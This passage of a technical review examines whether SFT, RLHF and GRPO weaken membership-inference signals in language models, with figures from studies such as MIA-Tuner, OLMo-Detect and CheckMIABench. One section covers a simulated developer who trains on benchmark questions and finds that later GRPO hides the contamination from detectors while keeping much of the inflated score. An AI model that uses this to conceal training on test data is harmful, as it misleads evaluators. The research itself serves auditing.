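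Lin and colleagues gave both models the same text, but Yang and colleagues measured each model on its own output, so the Yang figures partly reflect what each model had written. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues let the base model Llama-3-70B write most of an answer, but had a smaller chat model supply a word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. A few such words, mostly near the start, lowered the base model's branching factor. In another, they replaced the opening of an output with random tokens, and the branching factor rose sharply in both base and chat models before falling again. Random tokens are very different from a newspaper article, but the result suggests that a chat model's certainty depends heavily on having its own prose as context.

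Yang and colleagues used a story-writing task to separate the effects of the training stages in a few models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a third set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO then lowered it only to 2.17, as did DPO in a parallel version. When these branching factors are converted back into entropy, SFT accounts for about 87% of the total fall, so the difference between that base model and the finished PPO model mostly reflects SFT rather than RLHF.

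Reinforcement learning can nevertheless collapse a model's entropy even without SFT. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and its entropy quickly fell to a low level. A limit in GRPO contributes to this: within each batch, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token at 0.01 can therefore gain only 0.002 before reaching the limit, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy increased during training. Accuracy also kept improving when they held entropy near its original level, so a developer can get better answers without the collapse. Two RLVR models with similar benchmark results may therefore have quite different token probabilities.

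### Confidence in multiple-choice answers

The best-known evidence that RLHF distorts probabilities concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. The model's knowledge barely changed, with the base model averaging 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0% on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

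Some of this damage is easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an RLHF model looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on several tasks. The adjustment divides every log-probability by 2.5 and rescales the results, which turns a 95-to-5 split between two answers into roughly 76 to 24. It doesn't change the order of the answers, so the RLHF model must have kept much of the information about them in the base model's probabilities.

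Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) finds that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, harms it, and finds no significant further damage from RLHF. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, and reinforcement learning and DPO degraded it. The choice of SFT data could explain the conflict. The 2026 experiments used correct answers to the same kinds of task as the test, which directly trains a model to match its confidence to the facts, while the 2023 experiments used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses.

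Calibration results rest on the probabilities of a few short answers, so they provide little evidence about the likelihood of a news article. However, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. An auditor may therefore get different probabilities for a document depending on whether they put it in the model's turn, put it in the user's turn, or leave out the chat format.

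### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO without a KL penalty in others. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO moved the model less than SFT did, measured by KL divergence from the starting model on that task's prompts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also finds consistently lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after SFT in models trained on mathematics.

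Shenfeld and colleagues argue that GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does fairly often, because it learns from answers the model has just produced. SFT pulls the model towards whatever the dataset contains, however unlikely the model was to write it. GRPO also differs from SFT in penalising wrong answers, so they tested whether that was the cause. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. By this reasoning, DPO should move a model further than PPO, but Yang and colleagues found that the two lowered the branching factor equally in the one pipeline where they could compare them.

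The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the classifier's weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. An auditor therefore cannot infer much from a chat model's weights being close to the base model's.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting as a drop in scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, which does not show whether reinforcement learning leaves pretraining traces intact. A model can keep its benchmark scores while the likelihood of particular texts shifts, and the GRPO experiment by Dai and colleagues produced a large shift of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues also started from a model that had already gone through post-training, so their distances do not cover the step from base model to chat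 model.

### Text that the model did not write

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, came closest to the measurement that membership inference needs. They computed perplexity on nine collections of text for the base models Llama 2 and OLMo and for their chat versions, including Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. The collections included web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, and news stories published after the models were developed. The chat models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on conversations like those in their post-training data. Li and colleagues charted the increases but didn't list exact values. A hypothetical rise in perplexity from 8 to 10 would lower a text's loss score by 0.22, more than twice the membership gap in the worked example.

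A temperature adjustment would not fully repair this, because the ranking of words also got worse. Li and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict the last word of a narrative passage. From the 7-billion-parameter base model to its chat version, the average number of wrong words ranked above the right one rose from 7.6 to 10.0, and the share of passages with the right word ranked first fell from 68% to 57%. At 70 billion parameters, the average number of wrong words ranked higher rose from 6.2 to 8.6, but accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. These results are compatible with the stable rankings that Lin and colleagues found, since they looked at words that the chat model had chosen itself. Li and colleagues also gave the base and chat models further training on text from the same collections, and the chat models still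 performed worse.

It is less clear whether chat models make sharper predictions on other people's text. On its own output, the chat model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. But on human-written text, it gave slightly more tokens a probability above one in 100 million than the base model did. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO lowered entropy on prompts as well as answers, with a bigger drop on competition problems than on general instructions. Both findings could hold for a single model, because entropy depends mostly on the likelier tokens, while the count includes very unlikely ones. Min-K%++ is sensitive to sharpening, so an auditor should measure sharpening on documents rather than infer it from the model's answers.

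None of these measurements on ordinary text separates the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Li and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) has the same limitation. It finds that instruction-tuned models predict human reading behaviour worse than base models of equal perplexity, but notes that the developers of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Falcon had not released the resources needed to isolate the effect of RLHF. No published study seems to track the perplexity of web pages or books through SFT and then through RLHF. Dai and colleagues did isolate the effect of GRPO, but on solutions to mathematics problems.

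Li and colleagues' collections contain both the kinds of text used in pretraining and text too recent to have been in the corpus. Perplexity rose on both, so post-training also affects text the model had not trained on. But the older and newer texts also differ in subject and difficulty, so even if perplexity had risen more on the older texts, that would not establish that the gap between members and comparable non-members had narrowed.

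## Base and chat versions of released models compared

Testing whether post-training narrows the membership gap requires scoring members and non-members with both a base model and the chat model made from it. *MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for six pairs of released models, and every existing score it tested worked less well on the chat models. The drop ranged from almost nothing to most of the signal, depending on the model and the score. However, the members in the test set are years older than the non-members, so part of the drop may be unrelated to membership.

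### Six pairs of models

The texts were 128-token passages from Wikipedia articles about events. Articles created before 2017 served as members, on the assumption that all the developers had trained on Wikipedia. Articles about events after 1 March 2024 served as non-members, because all the models came out before then. Fu and colleagues named the set WikiMIA-24, after the older WikiMIA, whose non-members date from 2023 onwards. Each cell below gives the AUC for the base model, then the chat model.

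| Base model and chat model | Post-training | Perplexity | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-Chat-Base | SFT | 0.714 → 0.693 | 0.759 → 0.738 | 0.750 → 0.656 |
| Falcon-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct | SFT | 0.641 → 0.617 | 0.685 → 0.644 | 0.831 → 0.736 |
| LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B | SFT | 0.681 → 0.654 | 0.704 → 0.655 | 0.788 → 0.518 |
| Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 0.604 → 0.571 | 0.634 → 0.586 | 0.753 → 0.569 |
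| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 0.619 → 0.614 | 0.650 → 0.642 | 0.771 → 0.571 |
| Gemma-7B, Gemma-7B-it | SFT and RLHF | 0.589 → 0.520 | 0.617 → 0.531 | 0.756 → 0.528 |
| Average | | 0.641 → 0.612 | 0.675 → 0.633 | 0.775 → 0.596 |

Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as the loss score. If the scores of members and non-members are normally distributed with equal spread, the average AUCs imply that the gap between the two groups' mean scores, relative to that spread, shrank by about a fifth for perplexity, a quarter for Min-K% and two-thirds for Min-K%++. Fu and colleagues also tried zlib and three other scores, and the AUC fell in all 38 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same few models and texts, so they are far from independent. On the original WikiMIA, which they used for the Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA pairs, perplexity's average AUC fell less, from 0.643 to 0.626.

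Fu and colleagues do not say which of the chat models had RLHF. Meta used it for Llama 2 Chat and Google for the instruction-tuned Gemma, while the developers of the other four describe no reinforcement learning. The two RLHF models had the smallest and largest drops in perplexity's AUC, 0.005 for Llama 2 and 0.069 for Gemma. The largest drop for Min-K%++, 0.270, was in Vicuna, which had only SFT. So on this test set, large drops occurred with and without RLHF, and one RLHF model had almost no drop in perplexity's AUC. Two models from different companies are too few to estimate RLHF's typical effect, and both also went through SFT, so even their drops may not come from RLHF. Fu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the 0.005 drop for Llama 2 could easily be noise.

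The format of the text may also have affected the results. Fu and colleagues applied each existing score in the same way to base and chat models, and they give chat templates only for their own detector. So they probably fed the chat models plain article text, without the markers that normally open a user's or assistant's turn. A chat model can give the same words different probabilities inside and outside the chat format, so the drop might have been larger or smaller with a template. Scoring the same articles in both formats would show how much the format matters.

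Min-K%++ does much worse on the chat models mostly because its correction for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the model's predictions stops helping. Fu and colleagues tried ten values of $k$, including 100, at which both methods average over every token. Min-K% is then the plain loss score, and Min-K%++ differs from it only in the correction. The correction raised the average AUC from 0.641 to 0.755 in the base models, but only from 0.612 to 0.613 in the chat models. Falcon was the only chat model in which it still helped much, raising the AUC from 0.617 to 0.713. The average AUC of Min-K%++ on the chat models did not exceed 0.621 at any of the ten values of $k$.

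Sharper predictions would explain this, because they change $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at every position, but Fu and colleagues did not measure how sharp the models' predictions were on these articles. The correction's advantage in the base models may also have had little to do with membership, given how the test set separates members from non-members.

### Old events and recent events

WikiMIA-24 splits texts by date: its members are older texts, and its non-members postdate the models. The models cannot have trained on the non-members, because the events those articles describe had not happened yet. However, old and new articles also differ in ways unrelated to whether a model trained on them. A base model that never trained on Wikipedia's article about the 2016 Boston Marathon could still assign high likelihood to its sentences, because many other pages in the training data covered the race. The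 training data would contain no such coverage of an event from April 2024.

A blind baseline can reveal this kind of flaw. This is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone, without querying the model, so it should do no better than chance on a fair test set. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If every training text were given the same opening phrase, a blind classifier could pick out the members almost perfectly even if the model had retained nothing about them. The paper also cites a result by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, whose classifier used only the words in WikiMIA's articles. It identified 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, far better than the best published attack that queried the model. Fu and colleagues did not try a blind baseline on WikiMIA-24, where the gap in time is even wider.

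A drop in AUC on such a test set has several possible causes. Suppose that members score 0.20 higher than non-members in a base model, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in each group. Training on the members accounts for 0.05 of the gap, and the difference in dates accounts for 0.15. Here are three chat models that might result:

| | Gap from training | Gap from dates | AUC on the temporal split | AUC on matched texts |
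|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.638 | 0.535 |
| Chat model A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| Chat model B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.605 | 0.535 |
| Chat model C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.605 | 0.570 |

All three models have the same AUC on the temporal split, and the drop is close to the average Fu and colleagues found for perplexity. But post-training removed the trace in model A, left it unchanged in model B and doubled it in model C. Distinguishing these cases would require matched texts.

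Differences in date can also push two scores in opposite directions. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues compared one set of non-members with closely matched members and then with members drawn at random from the same source. For OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the random members were on average eight years older than the non-members and used noticeably different vocabulary. Switching from matched to random members raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31. Results for all 14 methods changed significantly on at least three of the seven collections tested this way. These experiments used only chat models, but they make it plausible that Min-K%++ and perplexity diverge on WikiMIA-24 partly because they respond differently to the dates.

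### How much signal a base model has to lose

Wang and colleagues found a way to match members and non-members without selecting similar texts. Developers shuffle the corpus before training, so the texts a model has already trained on follow the same distribution as those still to come. An evaluator can therefore test a copy of the model saved partway through training, using earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. For the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues used the copy saved at step 97,000 and drew non-members from the remaining 1,500 steps of the first pass through the data. Their blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected on a fair test set.

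The real attacks did no better. Across five Pythia base models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AUCs ranged from 0.506 to 0.513 for the loss score, from 0.489 to 0.502 for Min-K% and from 0.489 to 0.499 for Min-K%++. The standard error was about 0.013, so none of these AUCs is clearly different from guessing. The first-generation OLMo 7B had AUCs of 0.505, 0.504 and 0.490 for the same three scores.

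Fu and colleagues, by contrast, reported AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 for base Pythia on WikiMIA-24. Their model was larger, at 6.9 billion parameters, and they tested articles about events, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled from the whole corpus. Some kinds of text are easier to detect than others, likely including code from GitHub, according to Wang and colleagues. But these differences seem unlikely to explain all of the gap between 0.71 and 0.51. Much of the AUC on WikiMIA-24 probably reflects the articles' dates. If so, post-training had little membership signal to remove from these scores. Min-K%++ also had no advantage over plain loss on the matched texts, so the advantage it lost in Fu and colleagues' chat models may never have come from membership.

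Training can leave a detectable trace even when a simple score has an AUC near 0.5. Hayes and colleagues trained each model on a random half of one dataset and used the other half as non-members, so the two groups did not differ systematically by date. With 128 reference models for each attack, LiRA could detect members after a single training pass. Its AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size: it was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about one billion. LiRA can succeed where simple scores fail because its reference models correct for how predictable each text is.

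A weak loss score on the base model limits what a comparison with the chat model can show. If the base model's AUC is 0.51, post-training could erase the entire trace of membership and lower the AUC by only 0.01, which a test set of ordinary size would not detect. LiRA would be much more sensitive, but a proper attack on a chat model would require putting every reference model through the same post-training. A researcher might have to run the SFT and RLHF pipeline 128 times.

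### Is forgetting the explanation?

Fu and colleagues attribute their results to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. They believe instruction tuning or RLHF "obliterates the memorization trails left by the pre-training data". They did not test this interpretation, and some of their own numbers fit it poorly.

By the same bell-curve conversion, perplexity kept about 96% of its separation between members and non-members in Llama 2's chat model, while Min-K%++ kept only about 24%. If the traces of the training data had gone, every score that depends on them should have suffered, so the fall in Min-K%++ must have come largely from something else, such as its correction for $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Forgetting is a better candidate for Gemma, where perplexity kept only about 22% of its separation. Fu and colleagues also found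 that their own trained detector still worked on the chat models. They describe it as reactivating faded signals, which is a weaker claim than saying that the signals were obliterated.

The temporal split also makes a fall in AUC harder to interpret. A chat model might lose facts about 2016 events but keep its traces of particular articles. Old articles would then become harder to predict, whether or not they had been in the training data, and the AUC would fall. To distinguish this from a loss of membership traces, researchers would need articles from outside the training data that cover equally old events.

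Average log-likelihoods would test more directly than AUCs whether post-training erases traces of individual texts. If it does, members should lose more log-likelihood than comparable non-members. Fu and colleagues report only AUCs, which can also fall when scores become more scattered.

### Chat models tested on matched texts

OLMo-Detect provides the cleaner test set that this comparison needs, but Shi and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on it, not the base versions. Their results therefore show how much signal remains after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but not how much there was before.

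The benchmark covers nine collections of text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. For some collections, OLMo 2's developers had kept only documents above a quality threshold. For these, Shi and colleagues took members from documents just above the threshold and non-members from those just below it. They rejected any candidate non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, and they gave both groups nearly the same average length. A blind classifier based on word counts averaged an AUC of 0.50 and was within 0.02 of that on every collection.

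On the pretraining texts, perplexity had an average AUC of 0.56 across four chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and zlib had 0.59. Perplexity's AUC was 0.64 for web pages but only 0.48 for academic papers, which is no better than guessing. With 150 members and 150 non-members, the standard error for the web pages is about 0.03, so 0.64 is good evidence that some signal from pretraining remains in the chat models. The web pages may have been easier to detect because each appeared about nine times in the training data, compared with about once for the papers.

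Repetition does not explain the highest scores, though. Eight methods had an overall AUC of at least 0.60, and Shi and colleagues averaged these to compare kinds of text:

| Text | Phase of training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | Pretraining | 0.57 |
| Programming questions and answers | Mid-training | 0.61 |
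| GSM8K school mathematics problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| WildChat conversations | SFT | 0.62 |
| Preference pairs | DPO | 0.50 |
| GSM8K with worked examples | RLVR | 0.90 |
| MATH competition problems with worked examples | RLVR | 0.74 |

The GSM8K problems and the programming questions both come from mid-training and occurred about six times in the data, so neither timing nor repetition explains the difference between 0.88 and 0.61. Shi and colleagues conclude that purpose-built mathematics datasets are unusually easy to detect, while mathematical text from the web is not. This is possibly because OLMo 2 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics. If some of it is rewritten GSM8K problems, the model has effectively trained on those problems many more times than the number of exact copies suggests.

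These traces survive post-training. In the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 3, a newer family that also trained on GSM8K during mid-training, the average AUC of five leading scores was 0.97 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 32 billion. Likelihood still identifies these problems reliably, so post-training does not always remove membership signals. The result doesn't apply to a typical news article, for which the signal may have been weak even before post-training.

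Excluding the mathematics sets, texts from post-training were no easier to detect than texts from earlier stages. The same eight methods averaged 0.57 on pretraining texts, 0.61 on mid-training and 0.55 on post-training. This is surprising for SFT, because OLMo 2 made two passes over the data and SFT directly raises the likelihood of the responses. The WildChat result of 0.62 shows only a little of the expected signal. For DPO, an AUC of 0.50 is consistent with the training method, which raises the likelihood of a preferred response only relative to a rejected one. However, the DPO set has only about 110 members, so a weak signal could easily be missed.

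Most of the signal behind the 0.90 for GSM8K in the RLVR data probably comes from mid-training, when OLMo 2 trained on the same problems by next-token prediction. The score is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning leaves a strong trace.

### An indirect comparison with base models

Shi and colleagues also ran their five best scores on three models from outside the OLMo family. The two DCLM-Baseline models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, are almost certainly base models, because all their training data also went into OLMo 2's pretraining, which leaves no room for an instruction-tuning stage. The third model, SmolLM2-1.7B, has the name of the base release, and the chat release adds "Instruct" to that name.

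| Texts | Instruction-tuned OLMo 2 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1B: 0.59 | DCLM-Baseline-1B: 0.61 |
| Web pages | 1B: 0.59 | SmolLM2-1.7B: 0.62 |
| Mathematical web pages | 1B: 0.55 | DCLM-Baseline-1B: 0.54 |
| Mathematical web pages | 7B: 0.55 | DCLM-Baseline-7B: 0.56 |

These are averages over the five scores. On each score, the two models were within 0.04 of each other. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that their findings extend beyond OLMo 2, but it also roughly compares chat models with base models on matched text. The OLMo 2 models did not do much worse on the web pages than the other two, though they should have if post-training usually reduced these scores to chance.

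The comparison cannot rule out a modest effect. The models differ in the amount, order and repetition of their training data, and any of these differences could hide a loss caused by post-training. The web pages were slightly easier to detect in both comparison models, by 0.02 and 0.03. These gaps are about the size of the average drop in perplexity's AUC that Fu and colleagues found, but they are also within the uncertainty for a test set of this size.

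The five scores compared did not include Min-K%++, the method that lost the most on WikiMIA-24. Min-K%++ also did worse than Min-K% on the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, so an auditor with only a chat model has good reason to prefer zlib, Min-K% or plain perplexity. It remains unclear whether post-training caused the weakness of Min-K%++ on matched texts. Running OLMo-Detect on the base versions of OLMo 2 would help to answer this, and testing the versions saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR could show at which stage any change occurred.

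### When the private data comes after chat training

One result seems to point the other way. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that an instruction-tuned model usually revealed more about its training data than its base model did. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and its Instruct version on three datasets: HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers), MedInstruct (medical instructions) and CNN-DM (news articles with summaries). Both models were trained for two passes on the same 80% of each dataset. Non-members came from the rest, so the two groups do not differ by date. Their blind baseline scored between 0.485 and 0.536.

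| AUC after fine-tuning | Dataset | Started from base | Started from Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | HealthCareMagic | 0.708 | 0.770 |
| Loss | MedInstruct | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Loss | CNN-DM | 0.885 | 0.929 |
| Min-K% | HealthCareMagic | 0.763 | 0.837 |
| Min-K% | MedInstruct | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Min-K% | CNN-DM | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Min-K%++ | HealthCareMagic | 0.710 | 0.798 |
| Min-K%++ | MedInstruct | 0.787 | 0.810 |
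| Min-K%++ | CNN-DM | 0.794 | 0.861 |

The Instruct version was easier to attack in eight of these nine comparisons, though on MedInstruct the two versions were almost equal for the loss and Min-K%. The results were less consistent when Lu and colleagues allowed only 1% of non-members to be wrongly flagged. At that rate, Min-K% identified 41% of MedInstruct members in the model that started from base and 29% in the one that started from Instruct.

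In Lu and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning came before training on the private medical data, so it could only affect how strong a trace the later training left. The order is reversed for pretraining data, and Fu and colleagues tested that case by asking what happens to a trace of Wikipedia when a developer later turns the base model into a chat model. Lu and colleagues' result is relevant to a hospital deciding which model to fine-tune on its records, but it doesn't show whether RLHF has made a newspaper's articles harder to detect in pretraining data.

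Lu and colleagues' own attack, in-context probing, puts a related example before the text and measures how much the text's log-likelihood rises. A text the model has already trained on should gain less, because further training on it would make little difference. The researchers think instruction tuning makes models more vulnerable to this attack by making them better at using such examples. When the examples were built from the text itself, the attack's AUC on HealthCareMagic was 0.942 for the Instruct model and 0.763 for the base model, though on MedInstruct it was slightly higher for the base model. The explanation does not account for why the plain loss score, which uses no added examples, also worked better on the Instruct model.

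The high AUCs show that token probabilities in an instruction-tuned model can still carry a strong membership signal. Even Min-K%++ reached 0.80 to 0.86 on the three datasets, so instruction tuning does not permanently disable it. But two passes over a small dataset are a much stronger exposure than one pass through a web-scale corpus, and the final fine-tuning may also have undone some of the sharpening. Conditions are much less favourable for detecting a weak pretraining trace after later SFT and RLHF.

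## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to a model with known training data

Researchers can find out which stage of post-training weakens a membership score by training a model on known texts, then measuring the signal before and after adding reinforcement learning. The results so far depend on what they score. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can hide most of the signal in a model's confidence in its own answers. But most of the signal survived in the one experiment that tracked the likelihood of ordinary documents through post-training.

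### Benchmark questions before and after GRPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, simulated a developer who trains on benchmark questions to inflate a model's results. They used six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with 1,244 questions in total. They randomly split each benchmark in half into members (used in training) and non-members (left out), so the two groups do not differ by date.

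Wang and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, to generate a worked answer to each member question. They mixed three copies of each question and answer with 10,000 clean examples and ran five passes of SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the model trained on each answer 15 times. They then ran GRPO for 64 steps on 4,096 other mathematics problems, after removing any that overlapped with the benchmarks.

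An outside auditor would have the benchmark questions but not QwQ's answers, which the developer would keep private. So Wang and colleagues had the contaminated model write eight answers of its own to each question, and scored its confidence in them:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{\log \pi(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is one of the model's own answers and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. This score differs from the usual loss score because the model never trained on $y_i$. The rationale is that a model should assign higher probability to its own answers if it was trained on the question. The likelihood of the question itself predicted membership barely better than chance even before GRPO (AUC 0.52), as expected when SFT computes the loss only on response tokens.

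The table gives the average AUC over the six benchmarks. The last column comes from a longer run on 10,000 problems.

| Score | Before GRPO | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.508 |
| Min-K% | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.509 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.436 | 0.427 |
| LiRA (simplified) | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.718 |

The version of LiRA here uses one reference model instead of many and divides the target model's log-likelihood by the reference model's. After GRPO, it detected training data better than the loss score, which ended at chance. Comparing the target with another model could therefore still recover part of the membership signal.

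The developer would keep much of the benefit of cheating. Before GRPO, the contaminated model solved 47.2% of benchmark problems on average, compared with 38.4% for a model that had only clean SFT. After GRPO on clean data, they solved 45.6% and 40.5%, so the contaminated model's advantage fell from 8.8 percentage points to 5.0. Wang and colleagues report a remaining advantage of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage fell only from 7.4 points to 6.3, while the loss score's AUC dropped from 0.853 to 0.680.

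Extra training alone does not seem to explain the drop. When Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with four more passes of SFT on clean data, the detectors kept working on the contaminated Qwen model, and the benchmark average rose slightly to 47.5%.

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have only 30 questions each, split into 15 members and 15 non-members, so the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.11. LiRA's AUC on AIME 2024 rose from 0.820 to 0.878 after 64 steps of GRPO, although Wang and colleagues describe a consistent decrease across all methods and benchmarks. Their averages also give each AIME set as much weight as OlympiadBench, which has 674 questions. The main result still holds on OlympiadBench alone, where the standard error is about 0.02. The loss score's AUC fell there from 0.692 to 0.552, and LiRA's fell from 0.854 to 0.744.

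The drop was much smaller for questions unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro questions in fields such as law, history and health, the loss score's AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.887 and LiRA's from 0.967 to 0.939, so both remained very good detectors. On programming problems, the loss score's AUC fell from 0.649 to 0.543. GRPO on mathematics may have changed the model's mathematical and programming answers more than its answers about law.

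### How clipping could narrow the gap

Wang and colleagues blame a part of GRPO that PPO also has. GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage $A$, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

The algorithm then updates the model. For each token in a sampled answer, it computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer:

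$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Leaving aside any KL penalty, the training objective for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and simple advantages of +1 and −1, it works like this:

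| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect of a further update |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None from this token |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | None from this token |

Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, clipping makes the objective flat, so the token stops contributing to the update. The ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer starts at exactly 1, so clipping can matter only after the model has started to change, for instance when the developer makes several updates from the same batch.

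To connect this with membership, Wang and colleagues look at the model's loss per token, $\ell$, on its own correct answers. The gap between non-members $N$ and members $M$ is

$$G=\mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}_{M}[\ell\mid\text{correct}]$$

It is positive when the model is more confident on members. Their theorem gives the change in the average loss for one question after a small update of size $\eta$:

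$$\Delta_x\approx-\eta\,\mu(x)+\eta\,\beta(x)$$

Both terms depend on how hard the update pushes each token. The push is a quantity minus its average over the possible tokens at that position. That quantity is the advantage times the ratio, or zero if the clip has taken effect. The term $\mu(x)$ is the average push per token in correct answers. A larger push makes those answers more probable, which lowers their loss.

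The covariance term $\beta(x)$ measures whether correct answers with a higher loss also receive a larger total push. If they do, the model writes more of these unusual answers and its average loss goes up. If they receive a smaller push, the opposite happens.

An invented example shows how this could hide membership. Suppose a typical correct answer has a loss of 0.30 per token and an unusual one has a loss of 0.80. Also suppose unusual answers make up 20% of the model's correct answers to non-member questions but only 5% of those to member questions, because training on the member questions has made the model mostly use one approach.

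| | Average loss, non-members | Average loss, members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| After the share of unusual answers halves | 0.350 | 0.3125 | 0.0375 |

The gap has halved because the model now writes different answers, although the per-token likelihood of any particular answer has barely changed. Halving the probability of a 5,000-token answer, for example, changes its loss by only about 0.0001 per token.

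Wang and colleagues argue that clipping has this effect because unusual correct answers hit the limit more often, especially on non-member questions, where correct answers vary more. They contrast it with RAFT, a simple form of rejection sampling in which the model writes several answers and is trained on the correct ones with ordinary SFT. In their analysis, RAFT reinforces unusual correct answers more strongly because they pass through points where success was less certain. This raises the average loss on non-member questions and offsets the extra confidence that the model gains on those questions.

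The theorem splits the change into two terms but does not prove that the gap must shrink. That conclusion depends on the relative size of the terms for members and non-members, and the argument about their size is informal. For RAFT, Wang and colleagues cite their experiments as evidence that the terms roughly cancel. For GRPO, they also leave out the division by the group's standard deviation.

The theorem also treats the model as a lookup table and assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark's own questions, both members and non-members. Wang and colleagues' main experiment instead used only other problems, which could not change a lookup table's benchmark answers. In a variant, they added the member questions to the GRPO data, and the loss score's AUC fell slightly further, to 0.588, but the training data still included no non-members. The theorem can therefore explain the results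 only if the effect of clipping carries over from one question to another, which the theorem does not address.

### Training without the clip

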